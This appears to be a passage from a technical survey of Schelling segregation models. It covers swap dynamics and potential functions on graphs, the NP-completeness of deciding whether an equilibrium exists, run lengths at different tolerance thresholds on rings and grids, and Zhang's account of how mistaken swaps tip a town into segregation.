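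If degrees differ by two, a swap can leave the number of same-type edges unchanged, as on the ten-agent tree. On a rectangular grid with four neighbours, places have degree two at the corners, three along the sides and four inside. A swap there leaves the count unchanged only if a corner agent with no like neighbours trades places with an inside agent who has three out of four. The corner agent then gets one out of four and the inside agent two out of two. Before this can happen at the same corner again, both of the corner's neighbours must change colour. They are on the sides, where every swap adds a same-type edge, so swapping has to end. This argument fails on the tree, because a leaf's only neighbour is a middle place, which can change colour without adding to the count.

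When places can have up to eight neighbours, as on Schelling's checkerboard, corner places have three, side places five and inside places eight, and a swap can now reduce the number of same-type edges. Bilò and colleagues found a loop of four swaps. First, a side agent with 3 like neighbours out of 5 trades with an inside agent who has 3 out of 8. The side agent gets 5 out of 8 and the inside agent 2 out of 5, a gain of 0.025 each, and the town gains one same-type edge. Next, a corner agent with 1 out of 3 trades with an inside agent who has 5 out of 8. The corner agent gets 3 out of 8 and the inside agent 2 out of 3, and the town loses one same-type edge. Two more swaps with the same numbers restore the original map.

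With two types, a full checkerboard always has an equilibrium, but agents who swap whenever they can might never reach it. If the smaller group is large enough, filling rows with it one after another, along the shorter side of the board, produces an equilibrium. Smaller groups need special shapes, most of them roughly triangular and packed into a corner. On a board that wraps around, every place has eight neighbours, and swaps always come to rest.

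### Separate groups

Swapping can be guaranteed to end even when neighbourhoods differ in size. In *Metric Hedonic Games on the Line* (2026), agents belong to separate groups of various sizes, and everyone in a group is a neighbour of everyone else in it. Instead of a type, each agent has a position on a line, which could stand for age or income, and wants to share a group with agents close to it on the line. Swapping always ends, whether agents mind the average distance to others in their group, the largest distance or only distances beyond a cut-off.

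Two types with graded preferences are a special case of this, with every agent at one of two positions. Social welfare is then the potential function. If a swap raises each trader's utility by g, the other members of the two groups gain 2g in total, so welfare rises by 4g. A loop requires neighbourhoods that both differ in size and overlap, as they do on the ten-agent tree, where the neighbours of a middle place are not neighbours of one another.

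On maps with overlapping neighbourhoods, the outcome depends on which distance agents care about. *Schelling Games with Continuous Types* (2023) reports that an equilibrium may not exist if agents care about the average distance or use a cut-off. If they care only about the largest distance, swapping ends on every map.

Alimi, de la Haye and colleagues (2026), in *An Entropy Potential for Type-Composition Games*, found a new kind of potential function for a related case. Their agents move one at a time between shared places that can hold any number of people, and each agent's utility depends on the mix of types at its place, itself included. For a place with r red and b blue agents, take the number of different colour patterns they could form in a queue, (r + b)!/(r! b!), and multiply these numbers over all places. (The potential function is the logarithm of this product.)

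Suppose one place has three red agents and one blue, and another has one red and three blue. Each allows 4 patterns, so the product is 16. If the lone blue agent moves to join the other three, the places allow 1 and 5 patterns, and the product drops to 5. The mover's share of its own type rises from 1/4 to 4/5, a factor of 3.2, and the product falls by the same factor. These two factors are always equal, so every move that increases an agent's share lowers the product. For a fixed number of types, the number of such moves before agents stop grows at most as the cube of the number of agents.

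Alimi and colleagues note that researchers have repeatedly asked for potential functions for variants of Schelling's model. Their own function works because, in their model, everyone at a place has the same neighbourhood, which is not true on a map. The ten-agent tree rules out any potential function covering swaps on all maps.

### When only neighbours can swap

Agents that cannot settle under unrestricted swapping may settle if they can swap only with their neighbours. Bilò and colleagues showed how to construct an equilibrium for such local swaps on a tree. Their construction places all the red agents first and then all the blue ones, starting from the leaves and filling a position only when every position below it is full. Wherever a blue agent is directly above a red one, every agent below the red one is also red. The blue agent therefore refuses to swap with the red one, because it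 would then have only red neighbours.

On the ten-agent tree, the red agents could fill the first branch and both leaves of the second, with the blue agents in the middle of the second branch, on the third branch and on the root. The red agents on the second branch's leaves have utility 0, but their only neighbour, the blue agent in the middle, will not swap with them. If agents could swap at a distance, this arrangement would not be stable, because one of these red agents would swap with the blue agent on the root.

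With two types, local swapping on the rectangular grid with eight neighbours also always ends. Some local swaps reduce the number of same-type edges, but only by one, and only when they move an agent with no same-type neighbours out of a position on a side or in a corner. Before such a swap can happen again at the same position, other swaps must add more same-type edges than this one removed. In 2020, Bilò and colleagues left open whether every map has an equilibrium for local swaps.

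### How hard is it to tell whether a town can settle?

It is easy to check whether a given arrangement is an equilibrium by going through all pairs of agents and seeing whether both agents in any pair would gain from swapping. Finding out whether any equilibrium exists is much harder. The ten-agent tree has only 252 arrangements of its two colours, but a town of 100 places with 50 agents of each colour has about 10²⁹.

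Agarwal and colleagues proved that deciding whether a town has an equilibrium is NP-complete. This means that a fast method for every town would also give fast methods for a huge family of other problems, including many in scheduling and routing, and nobody knows a fast method for any of them. Their proof starts from one member of this family, the clique problem, which is to decide whether a network contains a group of k nodes that are all joined to one another. They turn the network into a town that has an equilibrium exactly when the network contains such a group.

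The town has k red agents who can move, a larger number of blue agents who can move, and many agents of both colours who never move. Its places fall into three districts.

- The first is a copy of the network, with immobile agents added so that every place has the same number of neighbours, D. If a group of k joined nodes exists, the red agents can occupy it and each get utility 1/2 + 1/(2D).
- The second offers red agents slightly less, 1/2 + 1/(4D), and has room for all but five of them.
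- The third contains the ten-agent tree, surrounded by so many immobile agents that every place in it has a utility close to 1/2.

If the group exists, red agents who occupy it have no reason to leave, and the town is at rest. If the group doesn't exist, at least one red agent in the first district would have a utility of at most 1/2 − 1/(2D) and could find an agent elsewhere to swap with. So in any equilibrium the red agents would have to fill the second district, but that leaves five red and five blue agents on the tree, where they can never settle.

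This construction relies on the agents who never move. Kreisel and colleagues removed them and proved that the problem is still NP-complete when every agent is free to trade. They replaced each immobile agent with an ordinary one and attached many extra leaves to its place, all filled with agents of the same type. The agent in the middle then has a utility so close to 1 that it chooses to stay. It was harder to ensure that no equilibrium puts the wrong type in these places. They did this by making the two types' areas so different in size and structure that whenever an agent is on the wrong side, some agent has a profitable swap.

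NP-completeness concerns the hardest towns, where some places have enormous numbers of neighbours and the map can't be drawn without crossing edges. As of 2022, it was not known whether the problem is still hard for maps without crossings or with a limit on the number of neighbours, which are more like real towns. On a tree, an algorithm that works from the leaves to the root can find the answer quickly if there are few types.

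### How easily does an equilibrium come apart?

Kreisel and colleagues asked how many edges one can delete from the map of a settled town, choosing the most damaging ones, before an agent wants to swap again. They asked the same about agents who leave town and whose places stay empty. The table gives their results for two types of agent when neither type is very small.

| Map | Deleted edges an equilibrium survives | Departures an equilibrium survives |
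|---|---|---|
| Everyone is everyone's neighbour | 0 | Any number |
| Ring | 0 | 0 |
| Line | From 0 to all, depending on the equilibrium | From 0 to all, depending on the equilibrium |
| Rectangular grid, four neighbours | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |

Only deleting an edge between agents of the same type can make a stable arrangement unstable. Deleting an edge between agents of different types gives both less reason to leave and makes each one's place less attractive to agents of the other type.

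When all agents are neighbours of one another, every arrangement is an equilibrium, because no move can change whom an agent lives next to. This remains true however many agents leave, but deleting one edge is enough to change it. With three red and three blue agents, each agent has two like neighbours out of five. If the edge between two red agents is deleted, each of them has one out of four. If one of them then swaps with a blue agent, the red agent has two out of five and the blue agent two out of four, so both gain.

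On a grid, whether an equilibrium survives the deletion of an edge depends on where the types have settled. If red agents fill the left half and blue agents the right, it survives the loss of any one edge. But if some red agents fill only the leftmost column, and all the blue agents lie between them and the other red agents, the red agent in the corner has only one red neighbour, and deleting the edge between those two restarts the swapping.

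If every hub on a map has at least α more leaves than neighbouring hubs, every equilibrium survives any α deletions. This condition does not guarantee that an equilibrium exists. The twelve-agent map with three hubs meets it for α = 1 but has no equilibrium when five agents are red and seven are blue.

These figures show how little it takes to restart trading, but not how long the trading then lasts. It can end after a single swap. The ring of eight settled as B B R R R R B B. If the edge between places 3 and 4 disappears, the red agent on place 3 has only a blue neighbour left, and it swaps with the blue agent on place 7. The ring is now a line with four red agents at one end and four blue agents at the other. Only the two agents at the border have an unlike neighbour, and neither would have a like neighbour after trading places, so no further deletion can unsettle them. Kreisel and colleagues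 left open how many agents typically move before a town settles again.

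## How segregated is a town when random swaps stop?

Random swaps on a ring can stop with the town nearly mixed or divided, depending largely on the threshold, which is the share of like neighbours each agent wants. If agents want half their neighbours to be like themselves, the length of the final single-type blocks depends on how far each agent looks, not on the size of the town. If they want slightly less than half, the blocks can be far longer. This section assumes that agents have threshold preferences and never make mistakes, and that a coin toss decides each agent's type at the start.

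Brandt and colleagues proved the result for τ = 1/2. They put n agents on a ring, each with w neighbours on either side, where n is much larger than w. Random pairs of discontented agents of opposite types trade places. Earlier mathematical work let agents make occasional mistakes, which leads to complete segregation in the long run. Without mistakes, the swaps stop long before the town is completely segregated.

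### Runs that never break up

A run is an unbroken stretch of agents of one type. On Schelling's line, where w = 4, a run of five red agents between blue ones looks like this: B B B B R R R R R B B B B. Each red agent is within four places of the other four, so at least four of its eight neighbours are red and it is content. Content agents don't trade, so none of the five will ever leave, whatever happens around them.

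A run of four red agents can be broken up, because if everyone else nearby is blue, each agent has only three red neighbours out of eight, which is too few. In general, a run becomes unbreakable when it has w + 1 members, and Brandt and colleagues call such a run a firewall.

An unbreakable run can still grow. Suppose the blue agent next to the five red ones isn't in an unbreakable blue run. Its four neighbours on the red side are all red, and at least one of the four on its other side must be red too, so it has at most three like neighbours and is discontented. When it swaps with a red agent, the run grows to six. The run stops growing when it reaches an unbreakable blue run or when no discontented red agent is left to swap with.

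If the ring has at least one unbreakable run and everyone ends up content, the whole ring must consist of such runs, each with at least five members when w = 4. Everyone is also content in a ring that alternates red and blue, which has no unbreakable run, but a ring colored by coin tosses almost always starts with at least one. Five agents in a row are the same color with probability 1/16, so the chance that a ring of 1,000 agents starts with no unbreakable run is below (15/16)²⁰⁰, or about three in a million.

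### How the runs form

Few unbreakable runs exist at the start if w is large, so most have to develop from looser majorities. The red lead at a place is the number of red agents minus the number of blue agents among the 2w + 1 places centred on it. Coin tosses typically produce a lead of around √w for one colour or the other. In some stretches several times w long, red leads by more than √w at every place. Brandt and colleagues showed that a block of 6w places contains such a stretch with probability above some fixed positive number, however large w is.

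Every blue agent in the stretch is discontented and every red agent is content, so at first blue agents leave, red agents replace them, and the red lead increases. But some red agents just outside the stretch may be discontented, and their departures reduce the red lead at the ends. If the lead disappears before the blue agents have left, the remaining blue agents become content and stay.

The outcome at each end depends on the order in which agents get their turn. Let a be the number of red agents in the w places just outside the stretch, and b the number of blue agents in the w + 1 places just inside. The red lead at the end place is 2(a − b) + 1. It stays positive if, among the agents who have not yet had their turn, there are always at least as many outside reds as inside blues.

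We can treat this as a vote count that goes through the agents from the last turn to the first, in which each outside red counts as a vote for one candidate and each inside blue as a vote for the other. The ballot theorem, from 1887, states that if a candidate wins by a votes to b and the votes are counted in random order, that candidate is ahead throughout with probability (a − b)/(a + b). Here a − b is more than √w/2 and a + b is at most 2w + 1, so the probability is at least about 1/(4√w). The condition must hold at both ends of the stretch, so the chance for the whole stretch is at least of order 1/w.

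The bound on run length follows:

1. A block of 6w places develops an unbreakable red run with probability of order 1/w or more.
2. Someone walking along the ring therefore passes at most about w such blocks, or some w² places, before reaching one. The same is true of blue runs.
3. A red run cannot extend past an unbreakable blue run, so the average run has length of order w² at most.

The calculation does not depend on the number of agents, because what happens to a stretch depends only on events near it. Very long runs are rare. The probability that a random agent belongs to a run longer than λw² is at most c^λ, where c is a constant below 1.

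Swapping makes the proof harder in one respect. If more red agents than blue ones are discontented across the town, each discontented blue agent has more possible partners and tends to swap sooner, so the order isn't quite random. Brandt and colleagues proved that the numbers of discontented red and blue agents stay nearly equal until few are left. Until then, a swap affects a neighbourhood in almost the same way as replacing one agent with a newcomer of the other type.

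They suspected that the true run length was of order w, not w². *Scaling limits of the Schelling model* (Holden and Sheffield, 2018) proved this for replacement. As w grows, the final pattern, measured in units of w, approaches a random pattern of blocks, each more than one unit long. For swaps, *Exponential Segregation in a Two-Dimensional Schelling Model with Tolerant Individuals* (Immorlica, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2015) cites a proof, then still in preparation, that the run length is also of order w.

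### Is that a segregated town?

Brandt and colleagues call the final state nearly integrated. This is a fair description of a large town as a whole, where red and blue blocks alternate thousands of times, but individual agents may have few neighbors of the other type.

The share of unlike neighbours follows from counting the pairs of neighbours that straddle each border. There is one such pair at distance 1, two at distance 2, and so on up to w at distance w, for a total of w(w + 1)/2. Each pair gives two agents an unlike neighbour. If the average run has length L and no run is shorter than w, the share of unlike neighbours on a ring is (w + 1)/(2L).

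Schelling's line had five borders and w = 4, which gives 5 × 20 = 100 unlike neighbours out of 540, and hence his figure of 81.5% like neighbours. Runs of length 3w give about 83% for large w. If every run had the minimum length of w + 1, exactly half of all neighbours would be unlike, as in a random town. So the result rules out segregation on the scale of the whole town but is compatible with strong segregation on the scale that agents care about.

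### What happens at other thresholds

Barmpalias and colleagues extended the analysis to the full range of thresholds. They found that the outcome changes at thresholds of 1/2 and κ (kappa), about 0.3531. Their results hold when w is large and n is much larger than w.

| Threshold | Final arrangement on the ring |
|---|---|
| τ < κ | Almost nobody ever moves, and runs stay as short as at the start |
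| τ = κ | Not analysed |
| κ < τ < 1/2 | Almost every agent is in a run whose length grows exponentially with w |
| τ = 1/2 | Runs have length of order w² at most |
| τ > 1/2 | Complete segregation, with one red run and one blue run |

When τ is below 1/2, a stretch can be permanent even if it isn't all one type. Suppose w = 4 and τ = 0.4. An agent is then content if its own type fills at least four of the nine places in its neighbourhood, including its own place, so it needs three like neighbours out of eight. In the stretch R R B R R, each red agent has the other three as neighbours and will never leave, even if the blue agent does. A stretch of w + 1 places is stable in this sense if it contains enough agents of one type to keep one another content.

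The value of κ comes from comparing how often stable stretches and discontented agents occur at the start. For thresholds between 1/4 and 1/2, both become exponentially rare as w grows, but at different rates. Each time w increases by one, the ratio of discontented agents to stable stretches is multiplied by about

(1/2 − τ)^(1 − 2τ) / (1 − τ)^(2 − 2τ).

This factor is 0.87 at τ = 0.30, 1 at τ = κ, and 1.16 at τ = 0.40. Ignoring terms that change much more slowly with w, it compounds at w = 100 to roughly one to two million at τ = 0.30 and four million to one at τ = 0.40.

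Below κ, a typical agent therefore almost certainly has stable stretches of both types on each side, closer than any discontented agent. These stretches stop any disturbance from further out, so the agents between them never move. Above κ, the nearest discontented agents are closer than the stable stretches.

### Why more tolerant agents can end up in longer runs

For demands between κ and 1/2, lower demands lead to more segregation because fewer agents are discontented at the start, so the runs begin farther apart and have more room to grow. The table gives the approximate share of initially discontented agents, calculated from coin tosses.

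| | τ = 0.40 | τ = 0.45 | τ = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 100 | 1 in 550 | 1 in 15 | almost 1 in 2 |
| w = 200 | 1 in 41,000 | 1 in 50 | almost 1 in 2 |

At τ = 0.40, a lone discontented blue agent sits in an area with unusually many red agents, and other blue agents nearby are close to being discontented too. When it leaves and a red agent arrives, some of those blue agents may want to leave as well. Barmpalias and colleagues proved that the disturbance then either dies out after a small number of changes or turns the whole neighbourhood red. The chance of it turning the neighbourhood red does not shrink to zero as w grows.

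The new red run then spreads in both directions. The blue agent at its edge has only red neighbours on one side, so all the blue neighbours it needs must be on the other side. At τ = 0.40, about 80% of the w + 1 places from the blue agent outwards would have to be blue. In a random area only about half are, and areas that reach 80% are even rarer than discontented agents. So the blue agent leaves, the red run advances by a place, and the next blue agent is in the same situation. The run generally keeps going until it meets a run that started from another discontented agent, which may be exponentially far away.

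At τ = 1/2, almost half the agents are discontented at the start. Runs of both types start everywhere, soon meet, and block one another.

Barmpalias and colleagues showed that, for any two thresholds between κ and 1/2, a random agent almost certainly ends up in a longer run under the lower threshold if w is large enough. At a fixed w, the length shrinks gradually as τ rises to 1/2, with no sudden drop just below that point. The contrast appears as w increases, because runs grow exponentially with w at a threshold of 0.48 and only polynomially at 0.50. The team illustrated this by simulating a ring of a million agents at both thresholds, with w = 1,500 and then w = 3,000.

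The effect occurs only when neighbourhoods are large. With w = 4, thresholds of 48% and 50% impose the same requirement, so we can learn little from the theorem about people who care only about the few houses next to theirs.

### Complete segregation above one-half

If agents demand more than half, w + 1 in a row are no longer safe, because the agents at the borders between runs are discontented. (With w = 4, this begins at thresholds above 5/9, because anything between 1/2 and 5/9 still comes to four neighbours out of eight.)

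Barmpalias and colleagues proved that complete segregation is then inevitable from almost every random start. They showed that a series of permitted swaps leads there from any arrangement. Suppose, for example, that a red run has at least 2w members and the agents at its ends are discontented. The red agent at either end can trade with the blue agent just beyond the other end, which shifts the run by one place. Repeating this moves the run along the ring until it touches another red agent and becomes longer. Random trading in a finite town must eventually follow such a series to the end, but the proof gives no useful estimate of how long that will take.

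It also relies on agents accepting swaps that don't improve their position. When a red agent moves from one end of a long run to the other, it typically has w red neighbours before and after. Barmpalias and colleagues allow this because neither trader ends up with fewer like neighbours. If both had to gain like neighbours, the run could not shift this way, and trading would eventually have to stop because each swap would add same-type edges.

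Such a rule can matter a lot in replacement dynamics. *Self-organized Segregation on the Grid* describes a version on the ring in which a newcomer arrives only if it would be content. Almost nothing happens once τ exceeds about 0.65, because a random town has hardly any places where such demanding agents would be content. In *The Schelling model on ℤ*, Deijfen and Hirscher (2019) found that the long-run behaviour of swaps on an infinite line also depends on whether agents refuse swaps that leave them no better off, and on whether there is a limit to how far they can move.

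### Two dimensions

Most towns are closer to a grid than to a ring, and on a grid it takes far more agents to form a patch that lasts. If each agent's neighbourhood is the square of 2w + 1 by 2w + 1 places centred on it, then w = 4 gives 81 places. An agent at the corner of a large, solid red square has only 25 red places in its neighbourhood, including its own, or 31%. An agent on a long straight edge has 45, or 56%. The corners therefore wear away, and a patch lasts only if its outline is nearly straight everywhere, which requires it to be large. Holden and Sheffield proved that at τ = 1/2 the smallest lasting patch has a diameter of at least order w² and at most order w³, whereas w + 1 agents were enough on a ring.

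Immorlica and colleagues studied thresholds slightly below 1/2, written as τ = (1 − ε)/2 for small ε, on a grid that wraps around. They defined an agent's region as the largest single-type square that contains the agent when trading stops. They proved that the expected radius of this region is at least e^(cε²w²) for some constant c, and that no larger power of ε or w is possible in the exponent. The radius is thus exponential in the area of a neighbourhood. As on the ring, the radius shrinks as τ approaches 1/2 from below.

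The mechanism differs from the one on the ring because most discontented agents on a grid set off only a few changes nearby. A large region has to start from what Immorlica and colleagues call a viral node, where one type's majority is slightly bigger than needed to make the other type discontented. At τ = 0.45, for instance, a blue agent is discontented if less than 45% of its neighbourhood is blue, but the node is viral only if the share is below 44.5%. Viral nodes are much rarer than discontented agents but still common enough to produce regions of the stated size.

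A region that starts at a viral node must then reach a given agent before a disturbance of the opposite type does. To show that this sometimes happens, Immorlica and colleagues compared the region's growth with a standard model of how an infection spreads across a grid with random delays. If w is large enough, nothing can break up a solid disc with a radius of at least w³.

Their theorem concerns the average over all agents, which could be large just because a minority end up in enormous regions. *Improved Intolerance Intervals and Size Bounds for a Schelling-Type Spin System* (2018) removes this weakness for a narrow range of thresholds. It shows that if τ is between about 0.488 and 0.512, but not exactly 1/2, any given agent almost surely ends up in an exponentially large region.

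For a wider range of thresholds, the results are again about averages. *Self-organized Segregation on the Grid* shows that the expected size of a region is exponentially large for thresholds between 0.433 and 1/2. Between 0.344 and 0.433, it is still exponentially large, but the regions may contain a few agents of the other type. The same results hold for the mirror images of these ranges above 1/2. *Unperturbed Schelling segregation in two or three dimensions* proved that almost no place changes type when the threshold is below 1/4. The case τ = 1/2 was still open in 2018. Holden and Sheffield present simulations, with w = 4, 8 and 12 on a grid 4,000 places wide, which suggest that the regions grow faster than in proportion to w.

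### What is still unproved for swaps on a grid

In all of these theorems about final regions on a grid, discontented agents change colour, as under the replacement rule, instead of swapping places. Unlike swaps, this can change the number of agents of each type, sometimes drastically. In *Unperturbed Schelling segregation in two or three dimensions*, the two types can have different thresholds. If one type's threshold is between about 0.365 and 1/2 and the other's is sufficiently lower, the more tolerant type takes over almost the whole grid.

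When both types have the same threshold below 1/2, there is good reason to expect swaps to produce regions similar to those produced by colour changes. On the ring, Brandt and colleagues and Barmpalias and colleagues both analysed colour changes first, then extended their results to swaps by proving that the numbers of discontented red and blue agents stay nearly equal. No one appears to have published such a proof for the final regions on a grid, so a small imbalance could build up over the long time that large regions take to grow, and alter their size.

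The closest result for swaps is a theorem by Holden and Sheffield about the beginning of the process at τ = 1/2, which holds in any number of dimensions. They considered a town whose width is a fixed multiple of w and let w grow. In two dimensions, the theorem covers roughly the time in which a fraction of order 1/w of the agents get a turn. With replacement, the red lead at a place then changes at a rate proportional to

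(share of its neighbourhood where red leads) − (share where blue leads).

The equation for swaps also depends on how much of the town each colour leads in. If red leads in exactly half of the town, the equation is the same as the one for replacement, apart from the speed. So early on, swaps and replacement push neighbourhoods in the same direction, as long as the town stays balanced. Holden and Sheffield listed the final arrangement in two or more dimensions as an open problem, even for replacement.

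## Why can segregation last when everyone prefers a mixed neighbourhood?

Segregation can last even if every agent prefers an evenly mixed neighbourhood, as long as agents also prefer living only among their own type to living only among the other. A segregated town has hardly any evenly mixed places, so an agent who leaves its own type's block usually ends up surrounded by the other type. A mixed town lacks this barrier to moving, and a few swaps made by mistake can start to segregate it.

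Unless stated otherwise, agents in this section have a single-peaked preference with its peak at one-half. In the version described earlier, utility was 0 at both ends of the scale. Here an agent with only like neighbours still has some utility, and the result depends on this difference between the two ends.

Zhang (2004), in *Residential segregation in an all-integrationist world*, started from a puzzle in American data. In a 1982 survey, 55.3% of black respondents said they would most like to live in a half-black, half-white neighbourhood. But in the 1990 census, only 2.9% of black residents in Chicago and 6.0% in Washington lived in neighbourhoods that were 40% to 60% black.

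### Occasional mistakes on a ring

Agents who never make mistakes can stop swapping in many different arrangements, as the previous section showed for the ring. Peyton Young let agents occasionally make a bad swap and asked which arrangements the town would then be in most of the time. *Is Segregation Robust?* (Bøg 2007) describes two versions of Young's model, from 1998 and 2001. In both, each agent has one neighbour on either side. Two agents swap if this benefits them as a pair, and with a small probability they swap even if it doesn't. In the 1998 version an agent is content with at least one like neighbour, and in the 2001 version it most wants one neighbour of each type.

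To see the effect of the mistakes, suppose each agent has utility 1 with one neighbour of each colour, 0.5 with two neighbours of its own colour, and 0 with two of the other colour. The ring has several runs of each colour, all at least two agents long.

- **Runs can disappear without a loss to the traders.** A red agent at the end of one run trades with a blue agent next to another red run. Both had one neighbour of each colour and still do, but the first red run is now one shorter and the second one longer. After enough such swaps, a run consists of a single red agent with utility 0. It can trade with a blue agent next to another red run, for a joint gain of 0.5, and then the blue runs on either side merge.
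- **A new run needs a harmful swap.** A red agent with at least one red neighbour has to settle inside a blue run (or the reverse), where it has no like neighbour. The two traders together lose at least 0.5.

If bigger losses make a swap rarer, runs merge more easily than they form, and the difference grows as mistakes become less likely. An arrangement is stochastically stable if the long-run share of time the town spends in it does not shrink to zero as the probability of mistakes does. In both versions of Young's model, only complete segregation is stochastically stable. A ring of alternating pairs, R R B B R R B B, gives everyone utility 1 in the 2001 version and is an equilibrium, but it is not stochastically stable.

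### Zhang's grid

Zhang moved the question to a full grid that wraps around, on which every agent has 2n neighbours. Utility rises in a straight line from 0 with no like neighbours to Z with n of them, then falls in a straight line to M with 2n, where Z > M > 0. With eight neighbours, Z = 1 and M = 0.5, it looks like this:

| Like neighbours | 0 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
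|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.5 |

In each period, chance picks two agents from different neighbourhoods. One can pay the other to agree, so only their joint gain, G, matters. They swap with probability

e^(βG) / (1 + e^(βG)).

This is the log-linear swap rule. If G is 0, two agents swap half the time. The parameter β measures how much the mix of neighbours matters compared with everything else about a home. At β = 0, agents swap half the time whatever the value of G, and at a very large β, harmful swaps almost never happen. A harmful swap, or "mistake", need not be an error, since an agent may have moved for a better school or a shorter journey to work.

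### Why profitable swaps remove mixed pairs

Two neighbouring places form a mixed pair if agents of different types live in them. Suppose a red agent with r red neighbours swaps with a blue agent elsewhere who has b blue neighbours.

1. After the swap, the red agent has 2n − b like neighbours and the blue agent has 2n − r.
2. The joint gain is therefore u(2n − b) + u(2n − r) − u(r) − u(b). Regrouped, this is [u(2n − r) − u(r)] + [u(2n − b) − u(b)], so each bracket compares a neighbourhood with its mirror image.
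3. If r is at most n, then u(r) = Zr/n and u(2n − r) = M + (Z − M)r/n. The difference is M(n − r)/n, and the same formula holds if r is above n. Z has dropped out.
4. Adding the two brackets gives G = M(2n − r − b)/n.
5. Before the swap, the two agents are in (2n − r) + (2n − b) mixed pairs. Afterwards they are in r + b. The number of mixed pairs falls by 2(2n − r − b).
6. The joint gain is thus M/(2n) times the number of mixed pairs removed.

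In the example with eight neighbours, suppose the red agent has 2 like neighbours and the blue agent has 3. After they swap, the red agent has 5 and the blue agent has 6. The red agent's utility rises from 0.5 to 0.875 and the blue agent's stays at 0.75, so the joint gain is 0.375. The number of mixed pairs that include either agent falls by 6, from 6 + 5 = 11 to 3 + 2 = 5.

Every jointly profitable swap reduces the number of mixed pairs, just as it increases same-type edges under graded preferences on a regular graph, even though the agents here prefer an even mix. An agent with too many like neighbours would gain from moving towards that mix, but can't find a partner for the swap. If a red agent with 7 like neighbours swapped with a blue agent who had 3, the red agent would end up with 5 and gain 0.25 in utility. The blue agent would end up with 1 and lose 0.5, which is more than the red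 agent's gain could compensate.

### What happens to the neighbours

A swap helps some neighbours and hurts others under graded preferences, but it can hurt almost all of them under single-peaked preferences. When a blue agent replaces a red agent in a mostly blue area, the remaining red agents become a smaller minority and the blue agents a larger majority, so both groups end up further from the mix they want.

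The table compares three swaps, with Z = 1, M = 0.5 and no neighbour in common.

| | Evenly mixed town | Partly sorted town | Two solid blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like neighbours of the two traders | 4 and 4 | 2 and 3 | 8 and 8 |
| Traders' joint gain | 0 | +0.375 | −1 |
| Effect on their 16 neighbours | −3 | −2.625 | +2 |
| Change in social welfare | −3 | −2.25 | +1 |
| Change in mixed pairs | 0 | −6 | +16 |
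| Probability of the swap at β = 10 | 50% | 98% | 1 in 22,000 |

The first column describes a checkerboard pattern, where every agent has four like neighbours and the ideal utility of 1. If a red and a blue agent swap places, each still has four like neighbours, so their own utility doesn't change. Around each place, however, four agents lose a like neighbour, which lowers their utility by 0.25 each, and four gain a fifth, which lowers theirs by 0.125 each. Some red and some blue agents now have only three like neighbours. Sorting begins when one of each colour swaps, since both then have five like neighbours and gain 0.125 in utility.

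(The second column assumes that each neighbour is already in the local majority or minority, or exactly balanced, so that the swap pushes everyone further from an even mix.)

In the last column, a red agent deep inside the red block swaps places with a blue agent deep inside the blue one. Each goes from eight like neighbours to none. All 16 neighbours would be slightly better off with one unlike neighbour, and their combined gain of 2 exceeds the traders' combined loss of 1. But the neighbours have no say in the swap, so it almost never happens. Segregation can last because no agent gains by leaving first, even if everyone would be better off once enough agents had left together.

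Most agents in a large divided town live deep inside a block and have utility M, while in an evenly mixed town everyone has Z. With the numbers above, segregation reduces the town's welfare by nearly half. Raising Z, which makes agents keener on mixing, would increase the loss but would not change which swaps are jointly profitable.

The number of mixed pairs shows how segregated a grid is, but it doesn't measure welfare. On a grid 30 places wide, the checkerboard has 1,800 mixed pairs, while alternating single rows of red and blue have 2,700. Yet each agent in those rows has two like neighbours out of eight and a utility of 0.5, so the first swaps would help the neighbours of the agents who swap as well as the agents themselves. Sorting lowers welfare only when it moves neighbourhoods past an even mix.

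Whether segregation is wasteful depends on the agents' preferences. In *A Dynamic Model of Residential Segregation*, Zhang (2004) gives black agents no racial preference and white agents a slight preference for white neighbours, and makes crowded areas more expensive. White agents outbid black agents for homes near other white agents, and the town segregates. Utility is linear in the number of neighbours of each type, so the combined effect on a mover's old and new neighbours equals the mover's own gain. Every profitable move therefore raises social welfare, and segregation is the best outcome. In the single-peaked model the utility curve bends, so a profitable move does not always raise social welfare.

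### How a town tips

The swap rule also determines how often each arrangement occurs in the long run. Consider two arrangements that differ by one swap. Chance picks the relevant pair of agents equally often in either arrangement, so only their willingness to swap differs, and it differs by a factor of e^(βG). Over a long history, the town must therefore spend e^(βG) times as long in the arrangement with the higher joint utility for that pair. Since G is M/(2n) times the difference in mixed pairs, each mixed pair fewer makes an arrangement more common by a factor of

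e^(βM/(2n)).

At β = 10 and M = 0.6, with eight neighbours, an arrangement occurs 2.1 times as often as one with one more mixed pair, and more than 10³² times as often as one with 100 more. As β grows without limit, only the arrangements with the fewest mixed pairs keep a positive share of the time, so only they are stochastically stable. On a grid with equal numbers of both types, these arrangements consist of two solid blocks.

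Zhang (2011), in *Tipping and Residential Segregation*, used this result to explain tipping, Schelling's term for a small disturbance that moves a neighbourhood from one equilibrium to a very different one. An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of all arrangements from which the town can return to that equilibrium without a harmful swap. Tipping happens when enough harmful swaps in a row move the town out of the basin. Swaps that don't harm the traders can then lead to a different equilibrium.

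Zhang measures an equilibrium's resistance to tipping by how soon the town typically returns to it. This resistance equals the share of time the town spends in that equilibrium in the long run. Schelling assumed that something from outside, such as a few newcomers, starts the tipping, but in Zhang's model the agents' own occasional mistakes are enough to start it.

Two simulations on a 30 × 30 grid, with Z = 1, M = 0.6 and β = 10, show the process.

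1. **Starting from stripes.** Two rows of black agents alternated with two rows of white ones. A typical agent had five like neighbours and a utility of 0.9, and no pair could gain by swapping. The town stayed like this for a while. Then mistaken swaps raised the number of mixed pairs from 1,260 to 1,359. After that the number fell steeply, and the town ended completely segregated.
2. **Starting from a checkerboard.** Everyone had the ideal mix, but the number of mixed pairs began to fall at once, because the first swaps cost the traders nothing. The best arrangement for everybody was less resistant to tipping than the stripes. This town also ended in two blocks.

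In both cases, later mistakes moved a few agents across the boundary without reversing the outcome. In Zhang's first paper, a simulation on a 100 × 100 grid also went from a checkerboard to almost complete separation.

The model has no discrimination and no income differences between the types. Zhang concludes that removing both from a real city might not be enough to integrate it, even if all its residents wanted integration. But the model can't show how much of the segregation in Chicago or Washington arises without discrimination or income differences.

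### How long is the long run?

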